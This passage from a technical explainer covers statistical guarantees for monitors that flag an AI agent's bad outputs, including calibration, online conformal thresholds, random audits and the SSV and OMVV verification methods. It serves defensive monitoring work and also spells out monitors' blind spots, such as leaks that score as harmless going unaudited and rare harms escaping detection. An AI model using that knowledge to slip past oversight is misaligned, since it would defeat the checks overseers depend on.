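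Foster and colleagues call the disadvantage of going through calibration "huge", because calibrated forecasts often converge much more slowly than methods that optimise the decisions directly. Ignoring constants, the 1998 rate for the $\ell_1$ error gives 464 outputs. Multiplying this by 21 gives 9,744, almost the loss from blocking every output, while exponential weights has a regret of at most 322 with a good step size. The comparison is a little unfair, since the regret of exponential weights is measured only against the monitors on its list. Foster and colleagues attribute the slower convergence to details that calibration has to get right even though they affect no decision. They propose checking calibration only where it affects decisions.

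### One set of forecasts for many users

Forecasts have the advantage that their users don't have to agree on how to penalize errors. Exponential weights learns for one loss function, so an owner who changes the penalty for a miss has to run it again. Omniprediction aims to produce a single set of forecasts for all users whose loss functions belong to a large family. Each user applies the decision rule that fits their own loss function and should do nearly as well, by that measure, as the best rule in a common benchmark.

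Here is what three users would do with the forecasts of 30% for 500 outputs and 1% for the rest, if a false alarm costs each of them 1:

| Cost of a miss | Block above | Decision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Allow everything | 400 |
| 20 | 4.8% | Block the 500 | 1,350 |
| 200 | 0.5% | Block everything | 9,800 |

None of the three could have reduced their loss by treating either group of outputs differently.

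A richer benchmark may contain rules that use more information than the forecast, such as which tool the agent used. For this case, Perdomo and Recht set two conditions on the forecasts. The user's actual total loss must be within $R_1$ of the total computed from the forecasts, and the actual total loss of each rule in the benchmark must be within $R_2$ of its own computed total. The user's decisions have a computed total no higher than any rule's, so their actual total loss exceeds that of the best rule by at most $R_1+R_2$. If both conditions hold for every user's losses, the same forecasts give every user this guarantee.

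Defensive forecasting can meet these conditions by using the losses as tests, but the resulting bound is large. For one user and a benchmark of constant actions, Perdomo and Recht's bound is $2B\sqrt{2T}$, where $B$ is the most that the label can change the loss of any one action. With $B=20$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 5,657, which is more than the loss of 4,000 from always allowing.

Their proof also requires the effect of the label on the user's loss to change continuously with the forecast. This effect jumps at a blocking threshold, where a bad label adds 20 to the loss if the forecast is just below 4.8% and subtracts 1 if it is just above. As with calibration, the user can soften the threshold, for instance by blocking at random near it, or the forecaster can randomise.

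Omniprediction is also closely related to calibration within groups. Derr and Williamson report a result by Gopalan and colleagues that a strong form of omniprediction, based on swap regret, is equivalent to multicalibration.

### Regret or calibration?

Derr and Williamson claim that regret and calibration are equivalent in their ability to evaluate forecasts, although the scores they produce are not comparable. They imagine gamblers who bet against each forecast, as Skeptic does, and can't expect to gain if the forecast is right. A calibration bet is the kind that Skeptic makes, which pays a multiple of $y-p$. A regret bet pays the loss of the forecast $p$ minus the loss of some alternative $c$. For squared error, this is

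$$(y-p)^2-(y-c)^2=2(c-p)\left(y-\frac{p+c}{2}\right)$$

If the forecast is 2% and the alternative is 3%, the bet pays $0.02\,(y-0.025)$. Fifty such bets pay $y-0.025$, almost the same as the calibration bet, which pays $y-0.02$. The gambler can make the difference as small as they like by choosing an alternative closer to 2%. A gambler who may choose any stake can therefore expose the same errors with either kind of bet.

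The usual scores don't allow free stakes. They also correspond to gamblers with different knowledge. For regret against the best constant forecast, the gambler knows only the overall share of bad outputs. For swap regret and calibration error, he knows the share at each forecast value, and for the Brier score, he knows every label. Calibration error and the Brier score differ in both stakes and knowledge, so Derr and Williamson consider it misguided to compare them. The three monitors show how far the scores can diverge:

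| Forecasts | Regret against best constant | Swap regret | Brier score | $\ell_1$ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 0 | 0 | 196 | 0 |
| 30% or 1% | −41 | 0.2 | 155 | 45 |
| 90% or 1% | 139 | 180 | 335 | 345 |

The first three columns of scores all use squared error. Within each row, these scores increase from left to right because a gambler who knows more can win more, and Derr and Williamson prove that this ordering holds in general. The $\ell_1$ error counts outputs, so its size can't be meaningfully compared with that of a Brier score.

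An owner with fixed costs and a good list of candidates should therefore measure regret in those costs. Calibration matters more if several users rely on the forecasts or the costs may change, but the owner must still combine it with a score that rewards forecasts for telling outputs apart, such as the Brier score.

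## How can a monitor keep its error rate at a target on any sequence?

To use a regret guarantee, the owner has to assign a weight to each kind of mistake, and it is hard to say how many false alarms are as bad as one leaked password. Choosing a target rate, such as "miss at most 10% of the bad outputs", is often easier. Conformal prediction turns that rate into a threshold on the monitor's score. The basic method needs exchangeable data, but an online version from 2021 keeps the long-run error rate near the target on every sequence.

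### Ranking a new output among old ones

A conformal method makes an error when the true answer falls outside its set of plausible answers. Coverage is the share of rounds without an error. For a monitor that flags or allows outputs, the set is the range of suspicion scores it flags. With a missed-detection target, an error is a bad output whose score falls outside this range. The monitor flags more outputs as the set grows, from none when the set is empty to all when it contains every score.

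Split conformal prediction is the standard version for exchangeable data. Its name comes from splitting past data into one part for training the monitor and another for setting the threshold. Suppose the owner has kept 99 bad outputs out of the training data. The owner sorts their suspicion scores and puts the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next bad output is exchangeable with these 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. The monitor misses it only if it ranks among the ten lowest, so the probability of a miss is 10% (ties aside). With $n$ past bad outputs and the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down,

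$$\Pr(\text{miss})=\frac{k}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

This holds for any monitor, but a useless one has to flag about 90% of all outputs to achieve it.

The 10% is also an average over the samples the owner might have collected. For a particular sample of 99, the true miss rate typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) quotes a bound on the expected difference for independent draws with continuously distributed scores. The bound is 6 points with 99 past scores and 0.5 points with 10,000.

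The guarantee fails if the data change. For example, if an update to the agent makes half of its bad outputs score below the threshold, the monitor misses that half until the threshold changes.

### Moving the threshold after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let each error correct the next decision. After a miss, the monitor flags a little more, and after a catch, it flags slightly less. With $\tau_n$ for the threshold at the $n$-th bad output, and $e_n=1$ if the monitor misses that output and 0 if it flags it, the rule is

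$$\tau_{n+1}=\tau_n-\eta\,(e_n-\alpha)$$

With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of $\eta=0.05$, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.045 and a catch raises it by 0.005, so nine catches offset one miss. Here are four bad outputs, starting from a threshold of 0.5:

| Score | Threshold | Result | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.500 | Flagged | 0.505 |
| 0.45 | 0.505 | Missed | 0.460 |
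| 0.48 | 0.460 | Flagged | 0.465 |
| 0.30 | 0.465 | Missed | 0.420 |

Adding up the updates over $N$ bad outputs gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(e_n-\alpha)=\frac{\tau_1-\tau_{N+1}}{\eta}$$

The left side is the number of misses minus the number that the target allows. In the table, that is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, which equals the fall in the threshold, 0.08, divided by 0.05. So the number of misses can move far from the number allowed only if the threshold moves far from its starting value.

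But the threshold can't go far. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and $B$. When the threshold is at or below 0, the monitor flags everything, so the next bad output is a catch and the threshold rises. When it is above $B$, the monitor allows everything, so the next bad output is a miss and the threshold falls. Every step is smaller than $\eta$, so a threshold that starts between 0 and $B$ never ends up more than $B+\eta$ from its starting point. Therefore

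$$\left\lvert\sum_{n=1}^{N}(e_n-\alpha)\right\rvert\le\frac{B+\eta}{\eta}$$

for every $N$ and every sequence, even if an adversary sees the threshold before choosing the next output. The argument uses no probabilities. It is bookkeeping of the same kind as in defensive forecasting, from which Perdomo and Recht also derive a method for online conformal prediction.

This proof uses the threshold form of the rule, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) analyse in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, but reverses its direction because a high score here means suspicious. Gibbs and Candès's original rule recomputes the distribution of recent scores and adjusts the nominal error level used to choose a threshold from it. They tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks with a 10% target. They show four of the stocks in detail, all cases where a fixed error level clearly failed,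 such as Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive rule's error rate over any 500 trading days stayed within the range expected if errors were independent and each had a 10% probability.

### How much 21 errors matter

With $B=1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the bound is 21 errors. If 10,000 labelled rounds all count, this is 0.21 percentage points. A false-alarm target is close to this case, because 9,800 of the 10,000 outputs in the running example are acceptable.

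For missed detections, the bound allows up to 41 misses among the 200 bad outputs instead of the target of 20. The 21 extra misses add 10.5 percentage points to the miss rate. A step size of 0.5 would reduce the bound to 3 extra misses, but a single miss would then lower the threshold by 0.45, almost half the range of scores.

The threshold's starting point also matters. If it starts at 0, it can fall no lower than −0.045, so by the formula above the monitor is never more than 0.9 misses over its allowance. The drawback is more false alarms, because the threshold rises by only 0.005 per catch and takes at least 100 bad outputs, half of those in the example, to reach 0.5.

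An owner who wants targets for both misses and false alarms needs two thresholds, a miss threshold updated on bad outputs and a false-alarm threshold updated on acceptable ones. If the miss threshold is lower, outputs that score between the two are too suspicious to allow under the miss target but not suspicious enough to block under the false-alarm target. The monitor can send those outputs to an audit.

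The rule also needs labels for outputs that the monitor allowed, because the monitor's misses are among them. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a harder setting, where the method receives a label only if it requests one instead of making a prediction.

### Meeting the target without looking at the outputs

A monitor could ignore the scores, flag everything until it has caught nine bad outputs, allow everything until it has missed one, and then start again. On any sequence, its number of misses would differ from 10% of the bad outputs by less than one, a tighter bound than the adaptive rule's 21. But if the bad outputs were evenly spread, it would raise about 8,800 false alarms, as many as the earlier monitor that blocked a random 90% of all outputs.

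Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues describe a similar rule in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), which produces the widest possible set in the first 90% of rounds and the narrowest in the rest. They point out that its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This regret is measured with the pinball loss, which multiplies the distance between the threshold and the score by $1-\alpha$ when the method errs and by $\alpha$ when it doesn't. The adaptive rule takes small steps downhill on this loss, as Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth explain in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025).

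Low regret doesn't guarantee the target error rate either. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, retell an example in which every score is the same. For a monitor, suppose every bad output scores 0.6 and the threshold in round $t$ is $0.6-1/\sqrt t$. The threshold approaches the ideal value, and after 10,000 rounds the regret is at most 20, or 0.002 per round. But the monitor never misses a bad output, so its miss rate is 0% instead of the target 10%. Liu and colleagues prove that a stricter quantity, linearised regret, controls both regret and the error rate. It is computed by replacing the loss in each round with a straight line that touches it at the chosen threshold.

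A stronger error guarantee can make the sets even less informative. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues consider methods that must achieve the target separately for every possible input, whatever the distribution. If no single input has a positive probability, every such method for numerical answers gives an infinitely large set at least 90% of the time. That is no more informative than returning everything with a probability of 90% and nothing otherwise. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026), Liang, Ren and Chen describe another uninformative method, which cuts the range of answers into many tiny intervals and keeps the same 90% of each. The resulting set contains about 90% of the answers for almost any smooth distribution, so it tells the reader almost nothing about which answers are likely.

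### Guarantees for the size of the sets

To be informative, a monitor therefore also needs a guarantee on the size of its sets. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, Vaidehi Srinivas proves such guarantees for intervals that should contain a number between 0 and 1. They compare the length of these intervals with that of the shortest fixed interval that would have met the target in hindsight. For a monitor, the comparable quantity to keep small is the number of acceptable outputs it flags.

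On exchangeable data, a method can with high probability keep its intervals as short as the benchmark's, down to a chosen minimum width, and exceed the target error rate by at most order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ after $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, this excess is about 3 percentage points after 10,000 rounds.

On arbitrary sequences, no method can always reach the target coverage with intervals nearly as short as the benchmark, which is the shortest fixed interval that covers the target share of the numbers in hindsight. Suppose the target is 50% and the numbers in the first half of the sequence are spread over the range from 0 to 0.01. In the second half, they either spread out over the whole range from 0 to 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001. If they spread out, the benchmark has a length of at most 0.01, because it can cover the first half and miss the second. If they shrink, its length is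 at most 0.0001, and a method that covered a good part of the first half has used intervals that are far too long. A method that covered little of the first half needs very long intervals in the second half if the numbers spread out. The method has to choose before it receives the second half, and the gap between its intervals and the benchmark can grow without limit as the ranges become more extreme.

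Srinivas's method for arbitrary sequences accepts more errors in return for short intervals. It keeps one interval until the interval has made too many errors. Then it finds the shortest interval that would have been good enough so far, stretches it by a factor $\mu$ and continues with that. Each restart tends to increase the length by a large factor, so there can't be many restarts, but each one can add another full quota of errors. The number of errors is at most of order

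$$\frac{\log(1/w)}{\log\mu}\,(\alpha T+1)$$

where $w$ is the minimum width. With intervals up to 5 times the benchmark's length and a minimum width of 0.001, that is about 4.3 times the target, ignoring constants. Srinivas shows that no method can do substantially better, even if it randomises and the adversary is oblivious. A method with this protection must also make more errors than necessary on some independent draws.

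The adaptive rule makes the opposite trade-off. Its error rate approaches the target on every sequence, which in the worst case requires sets far longer than the benchmark's. The rule's target stays at 90% coverage even in periods when the data are so spread out that it would be more efficient not to cover them.

### The cost of a tight long-run guarantee

In November 2026, Gui and colleagues showed that a tight long-run guarantee has a cost even if the data are independent draws. They compare a method with an ideal one that knows the distribution and has an error probability of exactly 10% in every round. The two disagree in a round if one makes an error and the other doesn't. Their question is how few disagreements a method can have on independent draws if, on every sequence and for every $N$, it must also satisfy

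$$\left\lvert\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_n-\alpha\right\rvert\le\kappa N^{-\beta}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the constraint tighter. The adaptive rule with a constant step satisfies it with $\beta=1$, because its error count stays within a fixed distance of the target.

Even the ideal method can't always satisfy such a tight constraint. It has an independent 10% chance of error in each round, so after 10,000 rounds it has made about 1,000 errors, with a standard deviation of 30, and about half the time the count is more than 21 away from 1,000. To stay within 21, a method has to change its decisions in response to errors that were pure chance, which moves its error probability away from 10%.

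The proof turns this into a rate by dividing the record into stretches of $n$ rounds. Over one stretch, the ideal method's error count typically deviates from its expected value by order $\sqrt n$, while the constrained count can deviate by at most order $N^{1-\beta}$. Choosing $n$ of order $N^{2-2\beta}$ makes the stretches long enough for the first deviation to be twice the second, so at least half of the first must come from disagreements. Each of the $N/n$ stretches then has order $\sqrt n$ disagreements, for a total of order $N/\sqrt n$, which is of order $N^\beta$.

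Learning the right threshold from past data leads to order $\sqrt N$ disagreements in the worst case, with or without the constraint. The smallest achievable number is therefore of order $N^{\max(1/2,\,\beta)}$, so the constraint raises the rate only when $\beta>1/2$.

Gui and colleagues reach this rate by overriding split conformal prediction only when the running error count is about to cross a limit. If another error would take the count over the upper limit, the method outputs the full set. If another success would take it below the lower limit, the method outputs the empty set to force an error. Otherwise it uses the ordinary threshold, which it always computes from all past scores.

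The adaptive rule needs more disagreements to give a long-run guarantee of the same order, because it moves the threshold after every label. With steps proportional to $n^{-(1-\beta)}$, it has order $N^{(1+\beta)/2}$ disagreements for scores whose density has positive upper and lower bounds. After 10,000 rounds, the rates give these numbers, without constants:

| $\beta$ | Allowed deviation in errors | Disagreements, truncation | Disagreements, adaptive rule |
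|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |

In simulations with 250,000 rounds and 500 repetitions, the adaptive rule accumulated disagreements faster than truncation for all three values of $\beta$.

The missing constants matter at this scale. Suppose the scores of the bad outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a constant step of 0.05, the miss probability keeps swinging by about 5 percentage points around the 10% target, causing roughly 375 disagreements in 10,000 rounds. By a rough calculation, truncation with the same limit of 21 errors would cause at most about 120 disagreements. So most of the adaptive rule's instability comes from its constant corrections, not the limit.

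### Limiting only the misses

If a monitor has caught more bad outputs than the target requires, truncation's lower limit makes it allow everything until a bad one gets through. The adaptive rule does the same thing more gradually by raising its threshold. An owner may want the monitor to flag less when it is doing well, but has no reason to require a minimum number of misses.

Gui and colleagues also analyse upper and lower limits that differ in strictness, where the looser limit determines how fast disagreements grow. A monitor with a strict upper limit on misses and no lower limit can therefore still keep disagreements to order $\sqrt N$.

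Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies the strictest version, in which the error rate so far may never exceed the target. With a 10% target, this allows no errors in the first nine rounds. A monitor would have to flag everything until it had caught nine bad outputs, which takes about 450 outputs in the running example. Even on independent draws from a known distribution, the constraint requires larger prediction sets. Under Liu's conditions on how set size varies with the error rate, the smallest possible total excess in set size over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T$ if only its expected value at a known final round matters, and of order $T^{1/3}$ if its expected value must stay low at every round.

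The simplest way to enforce the cap is to output the full set whenever another error would break it. Liu tested this on predictions of California house prices, in random order and with a 10% target. The adaptive rule exceeded its error allowance in every run without the cap, by up to 12 errors, and in no run with it. The cap made the average interval only 2.9% or 4.1% longer, depending on the prediction model. The random order makes these data exchangeable, so the experiment doesn't show how much the cap would lengthen intervals after a change in the data.

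Such a change could make the monitor flag many more outputs. If an update to the agent causes the ordinary threshold to miss half of the bad outputs, the error count soon reaches its limit. To get back to a 10% miss rate, the monitor then has to be flagging everything when about four in five of the bad outputs arrive. It still meets the guarantee, but mostly by behaving like the monitor that ignores the scores. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative in this situation.

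### Choosing the step size

With a constant step, the threshold never settles. For independent draws, a fixed scoring function and a rational target, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the adaptive rule covers everything infinitely often and also covers nothing infinitely often. In the example with evenly spread scores, the right threshold is 0.1, but three misses in quick succession are enough to push the monitor's threshold below zero, where it flags everything.

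They recommend steps that shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt n$, such as $n^{-0.6}$. On independent draws, the threshold then converges to the right value if there is only one. On arbitrary sequences, the error count stays within $(B+\eta_1)/\eta_N$ of the target, where $\eta_n$ is the $n$-th step. The constraint of Gui and colleagues is a reason not to seek a much tighter long-run guarantee. Steps of $n^{-0.6}$ correspond to $\beta=0.4$, and a guarantee tighter than $\beta=0.5$ would reduce accuracy in individual rounds whichever method the owner used.

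Angelopoulos and colleagues compared these steps with a constant step of 0.05 on electricity demand in New South Wales and on a shuffled set of images. The long-run error rates were indistinguishable, but with the constant step, the error probability in individual rounds kept oscillating. Over windows of 1,000 rounds, the constant step looked better because its error rate stayed closer to 10% than the best fixed threshold's did. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, in which the rule produces needlessly large sets after a run of chance errors to force some successes. An owner who judges a monitor by how steady its recent error rate looks would therefore wrongly choose the constant step.

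But shrinking steps have a weaker guarantee. With steps of $n^{-0.6}$ and scores between 0 and 1, the bound on errors above the target is about 502 after 10,000 counted rounds, instead of 21. After 200 bad outputs the bound is 48, so the monitor could miss 68 of them when the target allows 20. Truncation with $\kappa=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ would limit the misses to 34.

By the 10,000th round, the step has also shrunk to 0.004, too small to react quickly if the agent changes. The owner can enlarge the steps again when a change seems likely, and the long-run guarantee still holds if this is done rarely enough. Liu and colleagues use a method that has no step size. They treat the problem as an investment in two imaginary stocks, one that pays off when the method makes an error and one that pays off when it doesn't. They then derive the next set from a known strategy for dividing money between the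 two.

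## What if only some outputs are checked?

The threshold rules in the previous section need the label of every bad output, including those the monitor allowed. An owner who pays 10 dollars per audit can't afford to audit 10,000 outputs. Auditing only the suspicious ones would save money, but it would leave the allowed outputs without labels.

Suppose an update to the agent makes it write password leaks that look harmless. The leaks get good scores, so the monitor allows them and nobody checks them. The record shows no misses, so the threshold never moves. Learning theorists call this apple tasting feedback. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner sees the true label only in rounds where it predicts 1, which for a monitor would be the rounds where it raises an alarm.

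### Random audits

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the allowed outputs too. In the running example, auditing each of the 9,500 allowed outputs with 5% probability finds 2.5 of the 50 misses on average. Each miss has a 1 in 20 chance of being audited, so each one found counts as 20, and the estimated number of misses is 50 on average.

In symbols, let $x_t$ be the quantity to add up, here 1 if the monitor allowed a bad output and 0 otherwise. Let $q_t$ be the audit probability, and let $O_t$ be 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The owner adds up $O_t\,x_t/q_t$, which is zero in rounds without an audit and therefore never requires an unknown label. Its average over the random draw is

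$$q_t\cdot\frac{x_t}{q_t}+(1-q_t)\cdot 0=x_t$$

This calculation assumes nothing about how $x_t$ arose. An adversary may choose it after seeing all earlier audits, as long as the choice is final before the draw. The audit probability must be known and greater than zero. Statisticians call the method importance weighting, or the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (Zhao et al., 2025) adds it to the adaptive threshold rule by dividing each update by the probability that the label is available. The resulting rule has a long-run guarantee for the expected error rate.

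The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Each missed output contributes a variance of $(1-q)/q$, which is 19 at an audit rate of 5%. With 50 misses, the standard deviation is about 31, so estimates of 20 or 80 are quite likely. The audits also have a 7.7% chance of finding none of the 50, which would give an estimate of zero. Auditing 20% of the allowed outputs would reduce the standard deviation to 14 but cost 19,000 dollars instead of 4,750.

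### Two thresholds and three regions

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, combine random audits with moving thresholds in a method called Selective Strong Verification (SSV). In their work a high score means that an output is probably acceptable, the reverse of the earlier examples, and the rest of this section follows that convention. The monitor has two thresholds, which divide the scores into three regions:

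- Above the accept threshold, it allows the output, except for occasional random audits.
- Below the reject threshold, it blocks the output, again except for random audits.
- Between the thresholds, it always audits.

Whenever an output is audited, the monitor's decision matches the audit result. In the paper, the type-I error is the missed-detection rate and the type-II error is the false-alarm rate.

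The two thresholds come from comparing expected losses. Suppose that the outputs come from one distribution and the score $w$ is a calibrated probability that an output is acceptable. As before, a miss has a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 1. An audit has a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is $20(1-w)$ for allowing an output and $w$ for blocking it, so auditing has the lowest expected loss when $w$ is between 0.5 and 0.975. The 500 outputs with a 30% forecast have $w=0.7$, so the monitor audits them. The others have $w=0.99$, so it allows them. The total loss is 1,250, with 250 from the audits and 1,000 from the 50 misses. Blocking the 500 outputs instead would bring the total to 1,350. Kiyani and colleagues prove that for a calibrated score, some policy with two thresholds is always optimal.

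SSV itself doesn't assume calibration or a distribution. When an audit finds a bad output, SSV changes the accept threshold $\tau_A$ to

$$\max\left\{\tau_R,\;\tau_A+\eta\,\frac{\mathbf 1[w>\tau_A]-\alpha}{q}\right\}$$

Here $\tau_R$ is the reject threshold, $\alpha$ is the target for missed detections, and $\mathbf 1[w>\tau_A]$ is 1 if the score $w$ was above the accept threshold $\tau_A$ and 0 otherwise. The maximum stops the thresholds from crossing. A mirror-image rule moves the reject threshold when an audit finds an acceptable output.

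Dividing by $q$ makes the method react strongly when an audit finds a bad output above the threshold. Suppose the target is 10%, the step size is 0.05 and the random audit rate is 5%. If the accept threshold is 0.80 and an audit finds that an output with a score of 0.85 is bad, the threshold jumps by 0.9 to 1.70. No score is above 1, so the monitor no longer allows anything without an audit. Each later bad output lowers the threshold by only 0.005 on average, so it takes about 140 bad outputs, or about 7,000 outputs in total in the running example, before the monitor allows anything unaudited again. With a step size of 0.005, the jump would be 0.09, but the monitor would be slower to correct a threshold that is far too low.

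### The bound for 200 bad outputs

The main theorem of Kiyani and colleagues holds for every sequence of outputs, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the method's own random draws. If $N$ outputs are bad and $q$ is the lowest audit probability, the missed-detection rate is at most $\alpha+\Delta$, where

$$\Delta=\frac{1+2\eta/q}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}}+\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq}$$

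The same formula applies to false alarms, with $N$ as the number of acceptable outputs. The first part of the formula comes from adding up the threshold changes, as in the previous section. A single update can now be as large as $\eta/q$, so a threshold can overshoot the range of scores by that much at either end. The other two parts allow for bad luck in the random audits.

For missed detections, $N$ is 200, not 10,000. The table below gives the slack $\Delta$ in percentage points for $\delta=0.05$. The first row uses the bound for full labels from the previous section.

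| Case | Threshold part | Random part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, every bad output labelled, $\eta=0.05$ | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Misses, 5% audits, $\eta=0.05$ | 30 | 108 | 138 |
| Misses, 5% audits, $\eta=0.005$ | 120 | 108 | 228 |
| False alarms, 5% audits, $\eta=0.05$ | 0.6 | 13.7 | 14.3 |

The bounds in the second and third rows exceed 100%, so they guarantee nothing. A larger step size doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold part stays above $2/(qN)$, which is 20 points here. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, the owner would have to audit at least 11% of the outputs to bring the bound below 100%. At an audit rate of 5%, reducing the slack to 10 points takes about 19,000 bad outputs. At the running example's base rate, that means almost a million outputs in total and at least 480,000 dollars of audits.

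The bound is pessimistic because it treats every bad output as if the monitor had allowed it. If the monitor is close to its 10% target, only about 20 bad outputs score above the accept threshold. A rough calculation then gives a typical sampling error of 18 outputs, or 9 percentage points, which is still almost as large as the target. A sharper proof couldn't reduce this error much, since the random audits find only one of the 20 on average and have a 36% chance of finding none.

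The problem is worse for rarer harms. Suppose a type of leak occurs ten times in 10,000 outputs and the monitor allows all ten. Random audits of 5% of the allowed outputs have a 60% chance of missing all ten, and the threshold part of the bound alone comes to 600 points. Random audits can therefore keep the rate of a common failure near a target, but they provide almost no guarantee for a failure that happens a few times a year.

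The theorem also doesn't limit the number of audits. A monitor that audited everything would meet both targets perfectly, so only experiments can show how many audits SSV saves.

### Tests on mathematics and Sudoku

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. It produced one answer after another until SSV accepted one or the budget ran out. DeepSeek-Chat, another language model, scored the answers, and GPT-4o audited answers by comparing them with the answer key. In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini proposed digits one at a time for 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. DeepSeek-Chat scored each digit, and a program could audit it against the solution.

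The error rates ended close to their targets. With both targets at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.3% on three difficulty levels of MATH, and 5.4% and 5.3% on Sudoku. The Sudoku results also show how the number of audits falls as the targets become looser:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Audits per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
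| SSV, targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, targets of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| No audits | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, SSV needed 46% fewer audits and solved only about one percentage point fewer puzzles. The reduction in audits was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 audits per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 audits when the system audited every answer. DeepSeek-Chat was worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones on these problems, giving them average scores of 0.64 and 0.26, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on the easiest problems.

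But in these tests GPT-4o-mini got 52% of the hardest problems wrong and 8% of the easiest, so SSV had many more errors to learn from than it would in the running example. The step sizes and starting thresholds also varied between settings, whereas an owner would have to choose them before seeing the data. Kiyani and colleagues also acknowledge that SSV controls the error rates only on average over all rounds. The monitor could miss most bad outputs of one kind if its miss rate on the others was low enough.

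### Choosing among several monitors

A monitor that works well on easy problems may be overconfident on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends SSV to several monitors that are cheap to run. In each round, its method, OMVV, picks one monitor at random using exponential weights, and only that monitor scores the output. Each monitor has its own pair of thresholds.

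The loss of monitor $k$ combines its accuracy with its running cost $c_k$:

$$\ell_t(k)=\lambda\,(s_{k,t}-g_t)^2+(1-\lambda)\,c_k$$

Here $s_{k,t}$ is the monitor's score, $g_t$ is 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is bad, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of accuracy. The method knows the cost but learns the squared error only if it picked this monitor and there was an audit. In those rounds, it divides the squared error by the probability of both events, which is the probability of picking the monitor times the audit probability. In all other rounds, it counts the squared error as zero. The estimated loss is correct on average for the same reason as before. If the method picks a monitor with probability 19% and audits with probability 5%, it multiplies each squared error it observes by about 105. Learning only about the chosen option is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines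 called one-armed bandits.

With the best learning rate, the expected regret against the best single monitor is at most

$$\sqrt{2T\ln K\left(\frac{\lambda^2K}{q}+1-\lambda^2\right)}$$

For two monitors, 10,000 rounds, 5% audits and $\lambda=0.5$, the regret bound is 386. If both monitors' losses were visible in every round, exponential weights would have a bound of 59. The loss includes no penalty for audits and doesn't count misses directly, so low regret doesn't ensure that audits or misses will be rare.

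A separate theorem limits the error rates by applying the SSV bound to each monitor and combining the results. Each monitor has its own thresholds to learn, so the threshold part grows in proportion to the number of monitors. With two monitors and a step size of 0.05, this part rises from 30 to 60 points for the 200 bad outputs. If each monitor receives half of these outputs, the total slack is 236 points, compared with 138 for one monitor. The figure of 236 is slightly too low because the proof treats the number of bad outputs each monitor receives as fixed, although it depends on the method's random choices. Covering all possible numbers would repair the proof but increase the slack.

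Hajihashemi and Shen tested OMVV on four datasets in which blocks of easy and hard problems alternated. The monitors were two small Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which cost 10% and 20% as much to run as an audit. Both error targets were 20%. These are the results on MATH, where the single monitors used SSV:

| Method | Missed | False alarms | Audited | Cost per output | Problems solved |
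|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller monitor | 76.6% | 8.5% | 27.1% | 0.371 | 67.8% |
| Larger monitor | 58.5% | 8.1% | 14.3% | 0.343 | 69.8% |
| OMVV | 16.5% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 0.308 | 73.3% |

On all four datasets, OMVV met both targets at the lowest cost, while both single monitors exceeded the missed-detection target. The single monitors' results don't necessarily contradict the SSV theorem, which would allow a missed-detection rate of up to 89% with, for example, 600 bad answers, 5% random audits and a step size of 0.05.

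OMVV adjusted the monitors' scores as well as choosing between monitors, so the improvement isn't due only to the choice. The adjustment used the share of GPT-4o-mini's other answers to the same problem that agreed with the one under review. This probably helped a lot on MATH, where the monitors gave even wrong answers an average raw score of about 0.83 to 0.84. But OMVV did adapt its choice of monitor to difficulty. The probability of picking the smaller one fell from 55% on easy MATH problems to 19% on hard ones.

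OMVV is worse than SSV in one respect for a monitor meant to stop harm. If a random audit shows that an allowed output is bad, SSV blocks it, whereas OMVV uses the label only for learning and still lets the output through.

### Partial labels in conformal prediction

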